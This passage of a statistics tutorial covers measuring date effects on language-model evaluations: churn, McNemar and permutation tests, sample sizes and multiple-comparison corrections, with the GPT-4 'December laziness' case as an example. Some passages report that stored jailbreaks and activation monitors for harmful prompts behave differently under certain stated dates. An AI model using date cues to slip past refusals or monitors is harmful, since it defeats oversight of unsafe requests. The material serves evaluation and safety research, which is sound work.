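In one of the 24 combinations, gpt-oss-20B on IFEval, the score seems to depend on the date. Zahran and colleagues compared the plausible dates only with the baseline, and no loss was significant after correction. But the model scored 49.0% under one plausible date and 72.9% under another, a difference of 23 items. No pair of dates changed more than 32 results in that combination, so the most even split possible is 27 changes favoring the higher-scoring date and 4 favoring the other, which gives p ≈ 0.00003. This would remain significant after correcting for all 105 pairs of dates tested there,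 though perhaps not after correcting for the pairs in all 24 combinations.

Part of the cause is that the model often didn't reach a final answer. This happened in 42 of the 96 responses under 2 February 2024, the date with the lowest score, compared with 28 under the baseline.

Churn can't replace the McNemar test, because models with similar churn can have different changes in score. Kübler and colleagues used more than 25,000 items to compare a Llama model with two versions that did different parts of the computation in 8-bit numbers. Churn was 8.7% for the first version and 9.0% for the second, but the first version's score rose by 0.04 points while the second's fell by 0.79 points (one-sided p = 0.00002).

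### Which items change

Answers change most easily when the model is nearly undecided. On MMLU, the Llama 3.1 8B answers that changed with the date had an average probability of 41.9%, compared with 83.7% for those that stayed the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think this also explains why dates mattered less on ARC-Challenge, a science test on which the models were more accurate and better calibrated. The average gap between the best and worst dates was 1.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 3.8 on GPQA, a much harder science test.

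The gap in probability between a model's two most probable answers is a more direct measure of indecision. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small edits to French test questions and sorted the questions each model had answered correctly before the edits into four groups by this gap. In all six models, the group with the smallest gaps lost the most correct answers.

A fixed confidence threshold won't find the fragile items in every model. Gemma 3 4B was more confident in the answers that changed with the date than Llama was in those that never changed. Ranking items by confidence within each model is safer. A long answer can also diverge at any uncertain word, so the probability of the final letter is a poor guide to whether the answer will change.

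When no probabilities are available, repeated sampling can identify the stable questions. Kübler and colleagues ran a Llama model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model's result never changed on 5,604 of them. Dropping these questions cut the test by almost half but kept 86% of the questions whose results changed when the model was compressed to 4-bit numbers. An experimenter could screen questions for a date experiment this way, but churn among the remaining questions would overstate churn on the full test.

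Very fragile items can reveal changes too small to matter. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts whose two most probable first tokens are almost tied. They show that near temperature zero, even a tiny change in the model can noticeably alter the output for such a prompt. These prompts are useful for detecting whether a provider has changed a model at all, but in a date experiment, a test made up of them would show large changes for almost any edit.

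Selecting items by their outcome also produces sets whose outcomes change easily. Of Zahran and colleagues' 786 stored jailbreaks, all chosen because they had once succeeded, 54.3% failed under at least one of eight random plausible dates, but only 2.5% failed under all eight. Most of the failures therefore came from prompts near the boundary between success and failure. On harmless prompts not selected this way, the four models that don't reason before answering still answered 97% to 100% of the prompts they had answered under the baseline, under every plausible date. The formula for cancelling changes doesn't apply to the jailbreaks, because a set that contains only successes has no failures that could become successes and offset the losses.

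### Choosing the outcome measure

The choice of outcome depends on which behaviour the experimenter wants to learn about.

| Target | What to record for each item | How to compare two dates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right, wrong or no final answer | Score shift and McNemar test, with churn alongside |
| Refusal | Refused, answered or no final answer | McNemar test on refusals |
| Length | Number of words in the final answer | Average signed difference, permutation test |
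| Answer probability | Probability of the correct answer | Average signed difference, permutation test |
| Judged preference | Winner or tie, in both orders | Share of decisive verdicts for each date |

The scoring program can affect measured accuracy more than the date does. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting final answers from the same responses raised one model's GSM8K score from 23% to 57%. Experimenters should use the same rule for both dates and check that it works equally well on both sets of responses. Singh also recommends reporting churn alongside the score difference, since neither can be calculated from the other.

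Counting refusals requires a reliable way to label them. Zahran and colleagues used both a classifier and a search for phrases typical of refusals. The phrase search at first missed every refusal by gpt-oss because the model used a different kind of apostrophe. After they fixed this, the two methods still disagreed about one result. According to the phrase search, Mistral's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 83% to 73% under dates in 1963 and 1941, but the classifier showed no significant change. It therefore helps to have a person read the responses on which two methods disagree.

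When the software samples tokens, one response per prompt is a weak measure of whether the model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the rate at which refusal decisions flipped across random seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. It recommends at least three samples per prompt. The experimenter can then use a permutation test, instead of the McNemar test, to compare each prompt's refusal rates under the two dates.

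A permutation test works for any numerical outcome. It shuffles the date labels, as in the test for whole distributions of answers. For paired items, it swaps the two labels only within each item and recalculates the average difference. Kübler and colleagues recommend permutation tests for graded scores, and found that converting such scores to right or wrong loses useful information.

Differences in answer length must keep their plus or minus signs to show whether a date makes answers longer or shorter. Zahran and colleagues found that the length of final answers changed between two plausible dates by an average of 5% for Mistral and 27% for SmolLM3. They calculated these figures without signs, so the figures show that length varies but not that any date makes answers shorter. To test whether December shortens answers, the experimenter can take the logarithm of the ratio between the two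 lengths for each item, which keeps the sign and counts a 10% cut equally in short and long answers. Answers that hit the length limit need separate treatment, because a few endless responses can dominate an average.

Answer probability suits multiple-choice tests, but it missed most of the loss that Llama-3.2-3B's refusals caused under the 1941 date. Experimenters who care about deployed behaviour should therefore also score complete responses.

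Asking a judge which answer is better can detect differences in quality that a pass-or-fail check misses. The useful figure is the share of decisive verdicts that favour one date. Zahran and colleagues searched for dates that would change the output as much as possible. With those dates, the judge preferred the baseline answer in 83% of decisive verdicts on Llama-3.2-3B and 85% on Llama-3.1-8B. For the other four models, the share ranged from 38% to 61%, with no significant preference.

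A judge can be biased. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), when two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias left after correction can create a false winner. Showing each pair of answers in both orders removes a bias toward the first answer, but not a bias toward longer ones, which would matter if the date changed the length. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for correcting biased verdicts with a calibration set and calculating confidence intervals for the result. In a date experiment, the calibration set should include answers written under both dates, because the judge may make different errors on each.

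## How many prompts, dates and samples are needed?

In late 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, writing shorter code and sometimes telling people to fill in the rest themselves. One theory was that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch tested this on GPT-4 Turbo. He sent the same coding task with two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other December, and collected 477 answers under each. According to Lynch's post, which Willison reproduced, the May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with its standard error, gave a p-value of about 2 in 10 million.

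Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, tried to reproduce the result and failed. Arawjo also objected that Lynch had used the wrong test, because the answer lengths were not normally distributed.

### Was the replication large enough?

Lynch reported no standard deviation, but it can be estimated from the p-value, which corresponds to a difference of about 5.2 standard errors between the averages. The difference was 212 characters, so the standard error was about 41 characters and the standard deviation of individual answers was about 630. The standardised effect was therefore 212/630 = 0.337, or about a third of a standard deviation.

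The number of answers needed under each system prompt is

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² / (standardised effect)².

Here z_a is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% threshold, and z_b is 0.84 for 80% power. The formula gives about 140 answers per month. The table shows the power at other sample sizes if the true effect is as large as Lynch's estimate.

| Answers per month | Power |
|---|---|
| 80 | 56% |
| 120 | 74% |
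| 140 | 80% |
| 240 | 96% |
| 477 | 99.9% |

Arawjo seems to have tried to replicate the result at least twice. The first attempt was probably the one described in Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, which used 80 answers per month and got a p-value of about 0.089. The article doesn't name the person responsible, but they used ChainForge, a prompt-testing program that Arawjo helped to develop. In a later post, quoted by Science Times (2023), Arawjo wrote "Still can't reproduce at N=240", without saying whether 240 was the number per month or the total.

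The attempt with 80 answers per month had a 44% chance of missing an effect as large as Lynch's. The later attempt had a 4% chance of missing it if Arawjo collected 240 answers per month, but a 26% chance if 240 was the total. Which of these is correct is unclear from the published record, so the later attempt could be either fairly strong or rather weak evidence against an effect of that size.

The first attempt may have agreed with Lynch's. With 80 answers per month, a p-value of 0.089 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.27. If the December answers were again shorter, that is close to Lynch's 0.337 and well within the margin of error, but the Ximalaya account doesn't specify which month had the shorter answers. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reported that Lynch's results had been independently reproduced,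 so the record is mixed.

### Do the lengths have to be normally distributed?

Arawjo based the statistical objection on a Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data are normally distributed. Arawjo then ran a test suited to non-normal data and found no difference between the months, according to *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023).

This objection matters little with 477 answers per month. The t-test needs the difference between the two averages to be roughly normal, and the average of many answers usually is, even when individual answers are not. For example, the exponential distribution has a long tail on one side and a skewness of 2 (a symmetric distribution has 0), but the average of 477 exponential values has a skewness of only 0.09. Most of that cancels when one month's average is subtracted from the other's. Lynch's lengths were probably less skewed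 than exponential values, because their standard deviation was only 15% of their average.

The normal approximation is less accurate for very small p-values, so "2 in 10 million" is only a rough figure. But the true p-value would have to be about 200,000 times larger to exceed 0.05. The Shapiro–Wilk test doesn't show that the error is that large, because with a few hundred answers it can detect departures from normality too small to matter.

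Changing the test is also unlikely to explain the failed replication. The usual alternative to the t-test is the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the answers. If the data are normal, it needs only about 5% more answers to reach the same power.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that normal approximations work well for benchmarks with thousands of examples but give poor error estimates for those with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", the limit given in the paper's full title. Lynch had enough answers by that standard, but they all came from one prompt and two date strings.

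### One prompt and two date strings

Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and chief technology officer of Databricks, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". The p-value makes chance in the sampling of answers a very unlikely explanation. If Lynch had run the same two system prompts again, the December answers would almost certainly have been shorter again. But the p-value doesn't account for chance in which coding task Lynch picked or which words stood for each month.

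Answers that share a prompt and a date form a cluster. They tend to resemble one another, so each new one adds less information than an answer from a new cluster. The **design effect** measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1)ρ.

K is the number of answers in each cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Each answer counts as an independent observation if ρ is 0, while a whole cluster counts as only one if ρ is 1.

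Suppose that different ways of saying "December" or "May" typically moved the average length by 72 characters, or 1.7%. Then ρ is 72² / (72² + 630²), or 0.013. Even a ρ this small gives a design effect of about 7 when a cluster has 477 answers, so the 477 answers carry as much information as about 67 independent ones. Lynch's p-value would rise from 2 in 10 million to just above 0.05.

Lynch's data can't show whether 72 characters is realistic, because they include only one date string for each month. The length changes that Zahran and colleagues measured between dates don't settle it either, because they come from single answers, and averaging over hundreds of answers would remove much of that variation. Testing a second December date would have been a more useful check than collecting more answers under the first.

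Clustering affects ordinary benchmarks too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three tests in which questions come in groups. On DROP, which asks about 16 questions per passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

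For a comparison of two dates, Miller's method works as follows.

1. Calculate each item's difference between the dates and subtract the average difference.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
3. Square these totals, add them together and take the square root.
4. Divide by the number of items.

Another method is to resample whole clusters at random and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, has several paraphrases of each question and resamples questions rather than paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small, so the true errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

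### Samples, prompts and dates

A date experiment can be replicated across samples, prompts and dates, and replication at one level can't make up for a lack of it at another. More samples, meaning repeated answers to one prompt under one date, make the result for that prompt and date more precise. More prompts show whether the result holds for other tasks, and more dates show whether it holds for December in general.

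To see how much this matters, suppose an experimenter has the same budget as Lynch, whose test cost about $28 according to Ximalaya Technology Team. That buys 477 answers per month. The experimenter uses P prompts and D dates per month, with the same prompts in both months. The variance of the estimated difference between December and May is

2V_date/D + V_prompt/P + 2V_pair/m + 2V_s/477,

where m is the number of different pairings of a prompt with a date in each month. V_date is the variance between dates in the same month that affects all prompts alike. V_prompt is the variance in how prompts react to the month, V_pair is the variance in how a prompt reacts to a particular date string, and V_s is the sampling variance.

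The table assumes standard deviations of 50, 100, 150 and 630 characters for these four sources. Only the last comes from Lynch's data.

| Design | Prompts | Dates per month | Answers per prompt and date | Standard error (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch's design | 1 | 1 | 477 | 248 |
| More dates | 1 | 9 | 53 | 131 |
| More prompts | 477 | 1 | 1 | 82 |
| Both | 53 | 9 | 1 | 50 |
| A random day for each prompt | 477 | 31 | 1 | 44 |

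Under these assumptions, Lynch's difference of 212 characters would be less than one standard error. In the last design, which uses the same number of answers, it would be almost five standard errors. The exact figures depend on the assumed values, but if the total number of answers is fixed, adding prompts or dates can only shrink the first three terms of the formula.

In the last design, each prompt gets one random day in May and one in December. This works for comparing months, but it can't measure the effect of any particular day, because each day appears with only about 15 prompts. To study individual dates, an experimenter should run every prompt under every date.

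### How many dates?

The experimenter can test for a December effect by averaging the answers under each date and then running a permutation test that shuffles the month labels, December and May, among the dates. With one date per month there are only two ways to assign the labels, and they give differences of the same size, so the p-value is always 1. With three dates per month there are 20 ways, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four there are 70 ways, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. A test that makes no assumptions about how dates vary therefore needs at least four dates from each month to reach the 5% threshold.

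Four dates per month may be too few. The number needed for 80% power depends on the size of the December effect relative to the standard deviation between dates in the same month. If the effect is twice that standard deviation, a t-test on the date averages needs about 6 dates per month. If the two are equal, it needs 17, and if the effect is half the standard deviation, it needs 64. These numbers assume that each date is tested with enough prompts to make its average precise.

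*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) includes a test that treats the day as the unit. The researchers asked Claude models the same questions every day and also asked for their knowledge cutoff. Sonnet 5 answered "End of August 2026" on six days and "January 2026" on 23. Its comments averaged 82.5 characters on the August days and 71.0 on the January days. The researchers averaged the comment lengths for each day, then compared the observed difference between the two groups with the differences from all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29, which gave a p-value below 0.0001.

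The days were real dates rather than stated ones. All six August days fell within one week, so they were not a random selection, and a slow drift in the service could make that week differ from others. But slow drift would not produce the pattern in Sonnet 5's results. Its stated cutoff went back to "January 2026" for one day in the middle of that week, and the researchers report that its answers changed on exactly the days when the stated cutoff did.

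Stated dates that are close together may not count as separate observations. Zahran and colleagues tested monitors that flag harmful prompts by reading Llama-3.2-3B's internal activity. One type of monitor missed 2.4% of harmful prompts under the training date, and 3.7% to 4.4% under the eight plausible dates that most changed the model's output. Across 17 plausible dates, the monitors also raised fewer false alarms under dates that changed the output more (correlation −0.76).

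But all eight of those dates were in mid-December 2024 or mid-January. Among the other nine dates, the correlation was 0.15. Zahran and colleagues warn against counting the eight dates as eight independent observations, and it may be safer to treat them as two. To make a claim about December, an experimenter should therefore spread the dates across the month and over several years, rather than choosing 14, 15, 16 and 17 December 2024.

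The two Llama models seem to react to this time of year. Zahran and colleagues shortlisted the 48 dates that changed these models' output most, and 40 of them fell in mid-December or mid-January. None of those dates caused a significant loss of accuracy, and the result doesn't show that answers get shorter. But it suggests that the average date in December can differ from the average date in May, which is a reason to run Lynch's test properly.

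### A mixed model for items and dates

A mixed model estimates the month's effect and the different sources of variation together. For the length of answer k to item i under date t, it could be

yᵢₜₖ = μ + βMₜ + uᵢ + wᵢMₜ + vₜ + eᵢₜₖ.

Mₜ is 1 for a December date and 0 for a May date, so μ is the average length in May and β is the December effect. The other terms describe variation:

- uᵢ is the item's tendency to get long or short answers,
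- wᵢ is how much the item's reaction to December differs from the average,
- vₜ is the date's own effect,
- eᵢₜₖ is the remaining variation between answers.

The model treats u, w and v as random effects, so the items and dates in the experiment count as samples from larger populations. The uncertainty in β then includes the possibility that other items or dates would have given a different result. If every item has several answers under each date, the experimenter can add a random effect for each combination of item and date.

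Omitting vₜ means assuming that all December dates are interchangeable. With only one date per month, the model can't separate v from β, because the difference between the two dates is also the difference between the two months. So no analysis of Lynch's data could have provided evidence about December in general.

Many valid intervals account for only some sources of variation. Zahran and colleagues, for example, calculated their interval for median churn by resampling the prompts while keeping the models and the nine dates fixed. It shows how much the result might vary with other prompts, but not with other dates. The nine dates form 36 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each date appears in eight of them.

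For right-or-wrong outcomes, the same equation can describe the log-odds of a correct answer. This works less well with greedy decoding, because many items get the same result under every date, which makes their log-odds hard to estimate. Comparing average scores across dates is simpler and usually adequate if every item appears under every date.

### Sample sizes for right-or-wrong outcomes

Suppose the experimenter wants to compare two particular dates, using one answer per item under each. The sample size depends on the churn c and the smallest score shift d that the experimenter wants to detect:

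n = [z_a √c + z_b √(c − d²)]² / d².

If the date has no effect on the score, the standard error of the measured shift is √(c/n), so the measured shift must exceed z_a√(c/n) to be significant. If the true shift is d, the standard error is √((c − d²)/n). For 80% power, d must exceed that threshold by z_b standard errors. Solving for n gives the formula.

At the median churn of 6.6%, detecting a shift of 2 points takes

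[1.96 × √0.066 + 0.84 × √(0.066 − 0.0004)]² / 0.0004 ≈ 1,300 items.

If the experimenter gave each date a different set of items, and accuracy averaged 70%, each date would need about 8,200 items, for a total of 16,400 answers. The paired design needs only 2,600 answers because a model mostly gets the same items right under both dates. At 70% accuracy, a churn of 6.6% means that the two sets of results have a correlation of about 0.84.

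Experimenters should check which of these designs their software assumes. The standard formula in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, treats the two scores as unpaired. The library also offers a simulation in which the user can set how strongly the two results are correlated across items.

The next table gives the number of items for three levels of churn. Two of these levels are the lowest and highest averages among the six models that Zahran and colleagues tested.

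| Churn | 1-point shift | 2-point shift | 5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (Mistral-24B) | 2,100 | 530 | impossible |
| 6.6% (median) | 5,200 | 1,300 | 205 |
| 15.9% (SmolLM3-3B) | 12,500 | 3,100 | 500 |

The score can't move by more than the share of items that change (the churn), so a 5-point shift is impossible when churn is 2.7%. Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many items.

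The exact McNemar test is slightly stricter than the formula assumes, so detecting the 2-point shift at median churn would take about 1,400 items rather than 1,300. If the items come in related groups, the experimenter should also multiply the formula's result by the design effect. With groups of five items and a correlation of 0.1 between their date effects, the design effect is 1.4, so 1,300 items become about 1,800. Comparing many dates also requires more items, because each comparison has to pass a stricter threshold.

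Zahran and colleagues acknowledge that 96 items per test are too few to rule out small losses. At median churn, 96 items can't provide 80% power to detect any shift. Even if every changed answer were a loss, the exact McNemar test would give p < 0.05 only about 61% of the time, because that requires at least six changed answers. A harmful date would normally raise churn too, which is why 96 items were enough to detect the 18.8-point loss under the 1941 date.

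When the software samples its tokens and the experimenter averages K answers per item and date, Miller gives a formula that becomes, in the notation used earlier,

n = (z_a + z_b)² (V_d + 2V_s/K) / d².

With the earlier values of 0.005 for V_d and 0.10 for V_s, detecting a 2-point shift takes about 4,000 items with one answer per date (roughly 8,000 answers in total), or about 490 items with ten answers per date (roughly 9,800 in total).

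In Miller's example, which compares two different models, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, assuming the differences between their scores have a variance of 1/9. Miller therefore suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. Comparing two dates on one model should take fewer, because the results are more alike. At median churn, detecting a 3-point shift takes about 570 questions.

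### Pilots and simulation

To use these formulas, the experimenter needs a value for the churn or the variance, which can come from a small pilot or from published results. A pilot gives only a rough value. If 6 of 96 items change in a pilot, the 95% interval for the churn runs from about 2.3% to 13.1%, so detecting a 2-point shift could take anywhere from 450 to 2,600 items. Planning for a churn towards the upper end of the interval is safer.

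The size of the shift to look for, d, should be the smallest shift that would matter in practice, not the shift measured in the pilot. A shift measured on 96 items is mostly noise, and planning around one that happens to be large would make the main study too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) also advises against calculating a finished study's power from its own observed effect.

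When a design is too complicated for a formula, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. For a date experiment, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Choose the numbers of items, dates and answers.
2. Assume a true effect, and a variance for each source of variation, such as items, dates and sampling.
3. Generate an artificial set of results from these assumptions.
4. Analyse it in exactly the way planned for the real data, and record whether the effect is significant and in the right direction.
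5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The share of successes is the power.

Running the simulation with a true effect of zero checks the analysis, as comparing same-date runs does. If a simulation with realistic variation between dates gives significant results 30% of the time instead of 5%, the planned analysis is probably treating answers that share a date as independent.

A simulation that leaves out a source of variation will overestimate the power. Card and colleagues make this point about human ratings of text quality, where some raters give higher scores than others and some react more strongly to particular faults. They simulated ratings with the variation found in several real datasets. Most of those datasets had high variation, and at that level a design with 3 raters and 100 items had too little power to detect differences below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dates play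 a similar role to raters in a date experiment, so three dates are unlikely to represent December well.

The same paper shows that researchers often skipped this step. In 2020, a language test called MRPC had 1,725 items, enough to detect an improvement of about 1.6 points with 80% power. But papers that claimed a new record on it reported an average improvement of 0.6 points over their baselines. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the accuracy comparisons they collected had adequate power.

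### Why small studies exaggerate

A study with low power misses most real effects and, on average, overestimates the ones it finds, because only unusually large estimates can reach significance. Some significant estimates even have the wrong sign.

Suppose a date lowers a model's score by 2 points, with a churn of 6.6%, and an experimenter tests it on 96 items. The exact McNemar test would detect this drop about 4% of the time. The smallest significant difference is six losses and no gains, a measured drop of 6.2 points. Every significant result would therefore overstate the size of the true shift at least threefold, and about 1% of significant results would show a gain.

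The exaggeration is smaller when power is moderate. If the true standardised effect were Lynch's 0.337, significant results from studies with 80 answers per month would average about 0.45, roughly 30% too high. Lynch's own test had enough answers to avoid this form of exaggeration. But a striking difference on one prompt attracts attention, and people who try another prompt and find nothing may not post about it. The 5% reduction that Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported could therefore be larger than the average effect across coding tasks.

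Choosing the worst of several dates exaggerates the loss for the same reason, and measuring the chosen date's effect again on new items removes the bias. Zahran and colleagues used 32 prompts to guide their search for harmful dates, another 32 to choose the date that lowered accuracy most, and 96 new prompts to measure the loss. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, they found a date that lowered accuracy on the second set of prompts, but in 5 of those 14 the same date raised accuracy on the 96 new prompts.

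## What happens when many dates are tested?

An experimenter who tests enough dates will find one that seems to harm the model's performance. The year 2024 had 366 days, so choosing one as the baseline leaves 365 comparisons. If no date matters and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about 18 comparisons will be significant anyway. The worst of these dates will have a very small p-value, but its effect will probably disappear on new items.

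The exact McNemar test gives fewer false positives. With 96 items and the median churn of 6.6%, a harmless date reaches p < 0.05 about 1.3% of the time, so testing 365 harmless dates would produce about 5 false positives.

These are averages, and the number of significant dates can vary widely between experiments because all 365 comparisons share a baseline. Suppose the scores under different dates vary independently around the same mean. If the baseline date's score equals that mean, a 5% test will flag about 2 of the other dates. If it is one standard deviation from the mean, the test will flag about 14, and at two standard deviations about 80. An unusual baseline score is therefore the first explanation to check when 80 dates are significant and nearly all differ in the same direction.

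### Correcting for the number of dates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below 5% by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For a year of dates, the threshold becomes 0.05/365, or about 0.00014.

Holm's method sorts the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer dates. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out that neither method assumes anything about how the tests are related.

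The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the expected share of false positives among the flagged dates. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that threshold, and flags the dates with the k smallest p-values. The table applies all three methods to ten dates. The four dates not shown have p-values above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
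|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0210 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.2000 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Bonferroni flags two dates, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. Holm is suited to claiming that a particular date is harmful. Benjamini–Hochberg is suited to finding dates worth testing again, where a few false positives matter little. But when the dates share a baseline, false positives tend to occur together, so a search may produce none in most experiments and dozens in a few.

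Correcting for multiple comparisons often removes findings. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Of the 15 pairs of models, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. The paper that introduces *evalci* reanalyses a published MMLU ranking of nine models and finds that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models are not significant after Holm's correction.

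That reanalysis corrects for all 36 possible pairs of models, although it highlights only 8. Likewise, if an experimenter tests 365 dates and writes about only 5, the family still contains 365 tests.

### Using the largest difference

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated. In a simulation of four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false positive among the six pairwise tests 19% of the time, compared with the 26% expected for independent tests. The tests were correlated because each model appeared in several pairs. Comparisons that share a baseline date are correlated for the same reason.

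A permutation test can account for this. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes the method for brain images, where researchers run a test at every point of the image. For dates, it works as follows.

1. For each date, divide its score difference from the baseline by the standard error.
2. Shuffle the date labels within each item, recalculate all 365 values, and record only the largest, ignoring plus and minus signs.
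3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
4. A date's corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the largest value was at least as large as that date's real value.

Every shuffle keeps the shared baseline, so the threshold accounts for the correlation it creates between dates. According to *PERMUTOOLS*, a software package for permutation tests, this method misses fewer real effects than the Bonferroni or Holm corrections. With 365 dates and independent scores, a date must differ from the baseline by about 3.6 standard errors to be significant, compared with 3.8 under Bonferroni.

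It also needs fewer shuffles. With a separate permutation test of 1,000 shuffles for each date, no p-value could fall below about 0.001. A Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by 365, which raises that minimum to about 0.36, so no date could be significant.

If some dates do matter, this method's risk of wrongly flagging another date may exceed 5%. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* notes that a closely related method, based on the smallest p-value, in general controls the family-wise error rate only when none of the effects is real.

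### What the correction costs

Without correction, the exact McNemar test needs at least six changed answers, all in the same direction, to reach p < 0.05. After a Bonferroni correction for 365 dates, it needs at least 14, because 13 give p = 2/2¹³ ≈ 0.00024, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.05/365 ≈ 0.00014. On 96 items, 14 losses and no gains is a drop of 14.6 percentage points, the smallest drop the corrected test can detect.

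The next table shows how many items an experimenter needs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift on one particular date, at the median churn of 6.6%.

| Comparison | Threshold for p | Items |
|---|---|---|
| One date with the baseline | 0.05 | 1,300 |
| 5 dates with the baseline, Bonferroni | 0.01 | 1,900 |
| 12 dates with the baseline, Bonferroni | 0.004 | 2,300 |
| 365 dates with the baseline, Bonferroni | 0.00014 | 3,600 |
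| 365 dates with the baseline, largest difference | 0.00035 | 3,200 |
| Each of 366 dates with the average of the others | 0.00014 | 1,800 |

The number of items rises slowly, from 1,300 to 3,600, as the number of comparisons rises from 1 to 365. But each item has to run under every date, so the total number of answers rises from 2,600 to about 1.3 million.

The design in the last row needs fewer samples because half the noise in an ordinary comparison comes from the baseline date. Averaging over the other 365 dates removes almost all of that noise if the dates vary independently. The experiment then tests whether a date is unusual, rather than whether it differs from one arbitrary day.

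Another option is to screen many dates on a small set of items and retest the five worst dates on new items. The retest needs a correction for only five comparisons, so 1,900 items are enough, but the screening may miss a harmful date.

*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of why people label the same sentences differently, draws a conclusion from a test only if the test had at least 80% power at the corrected threshold. By that rule, testing a year of dates on 96 items would support no conclusion about 2-point shifts.

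### The plausible dates after correction

Zahran and colleagues tested plausible dates in two ways. They compared eight random dates with the baseline for each of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, for a total of 192 tests. They also tested the six dates from 2024 to 2026 that most changed each combination's output, adding 144 tests.

No loss of accuracy was significant after Bonferroni correction in either family. The smallest p-value for a loss under a random date was 0.035, above the corrected threshold of 0.00026. It came from SmolLM3 on MMLU with the date 10 January 2024, where the score fell by 9.4 points.

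Even without correction for multiple testing, only 2 of the 192 random-date tests gave p < 0.05, and one of those was a gain. A 5% false-positive rate would produce about 10, but the exact test's rate at the median churn is 1.3%, which predicts two or three. None of the 144 tests of the high-impact dates gave p < 0.05.

These results are consistent with dates having no effect on accuracy, but they are weak evidence for that. An effect would have been statistically significant at either corrected threshold only if at least 13 answers had changed in the same direction, a loss of 13.5 percentage points.

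On average, the six high-impact dates lowered scores no more than the random dates did in 21 of the 24 combinations, and scores under both were slightly above the baseline. In the other three (Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU and IFEval, and gpt-oss-20B on IFEval), the high-impact dates lowered scores by an average of 2.8 to 5.6 points, while the effect of the random dates ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 2.1. The comparison within each combination is fair because the researchers chose the dates by their effect on other prompts, without looking at accuracy. But picking out three of the 24 combinations after seeing the results reintroduces the multiple-testing problem.

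Some effects of plausible dates survived correction when the researchers measured a different outcome. They tested their activation monitors under 25 dates and used Holm's method to correct for the number of dates. The monitors missed significantly more harmful prompts under all eight of the dates that most changed the model's output. One random date, 23 February 2026, raised the false-alarm rate by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, which was also significant. The false-alarm test used 1,202 harmless prompts and counted how many of 14 layers flagged each one, so it could detect much smaller shifts than a test of 96 right-or-wrong answers. However, the researchers chose those 14 layers after inspecting the results, and they acknowledge that Holm's correction does not account for that choice.

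### One test for all dates

Many experimenters first want to know whether the date matters at all, and a single test can address that. For right-or-wrong outcomes the usual choice is Cochran's Q, which extends the McNemar test to more than two dates:

Q = k(k − 1) Σⱼ(Xⱼ − X̄)² / Σᵢ Rᵢ(k − Rᵢ).

Here k is the number of dates, Xⱼ is the number of items the model gets right under date j, and X̄ is the average of the Xⱼ. Rᵢ is the number of dates under which the model gets item i right. An item with the same result under every date adds nothing to the denominator.

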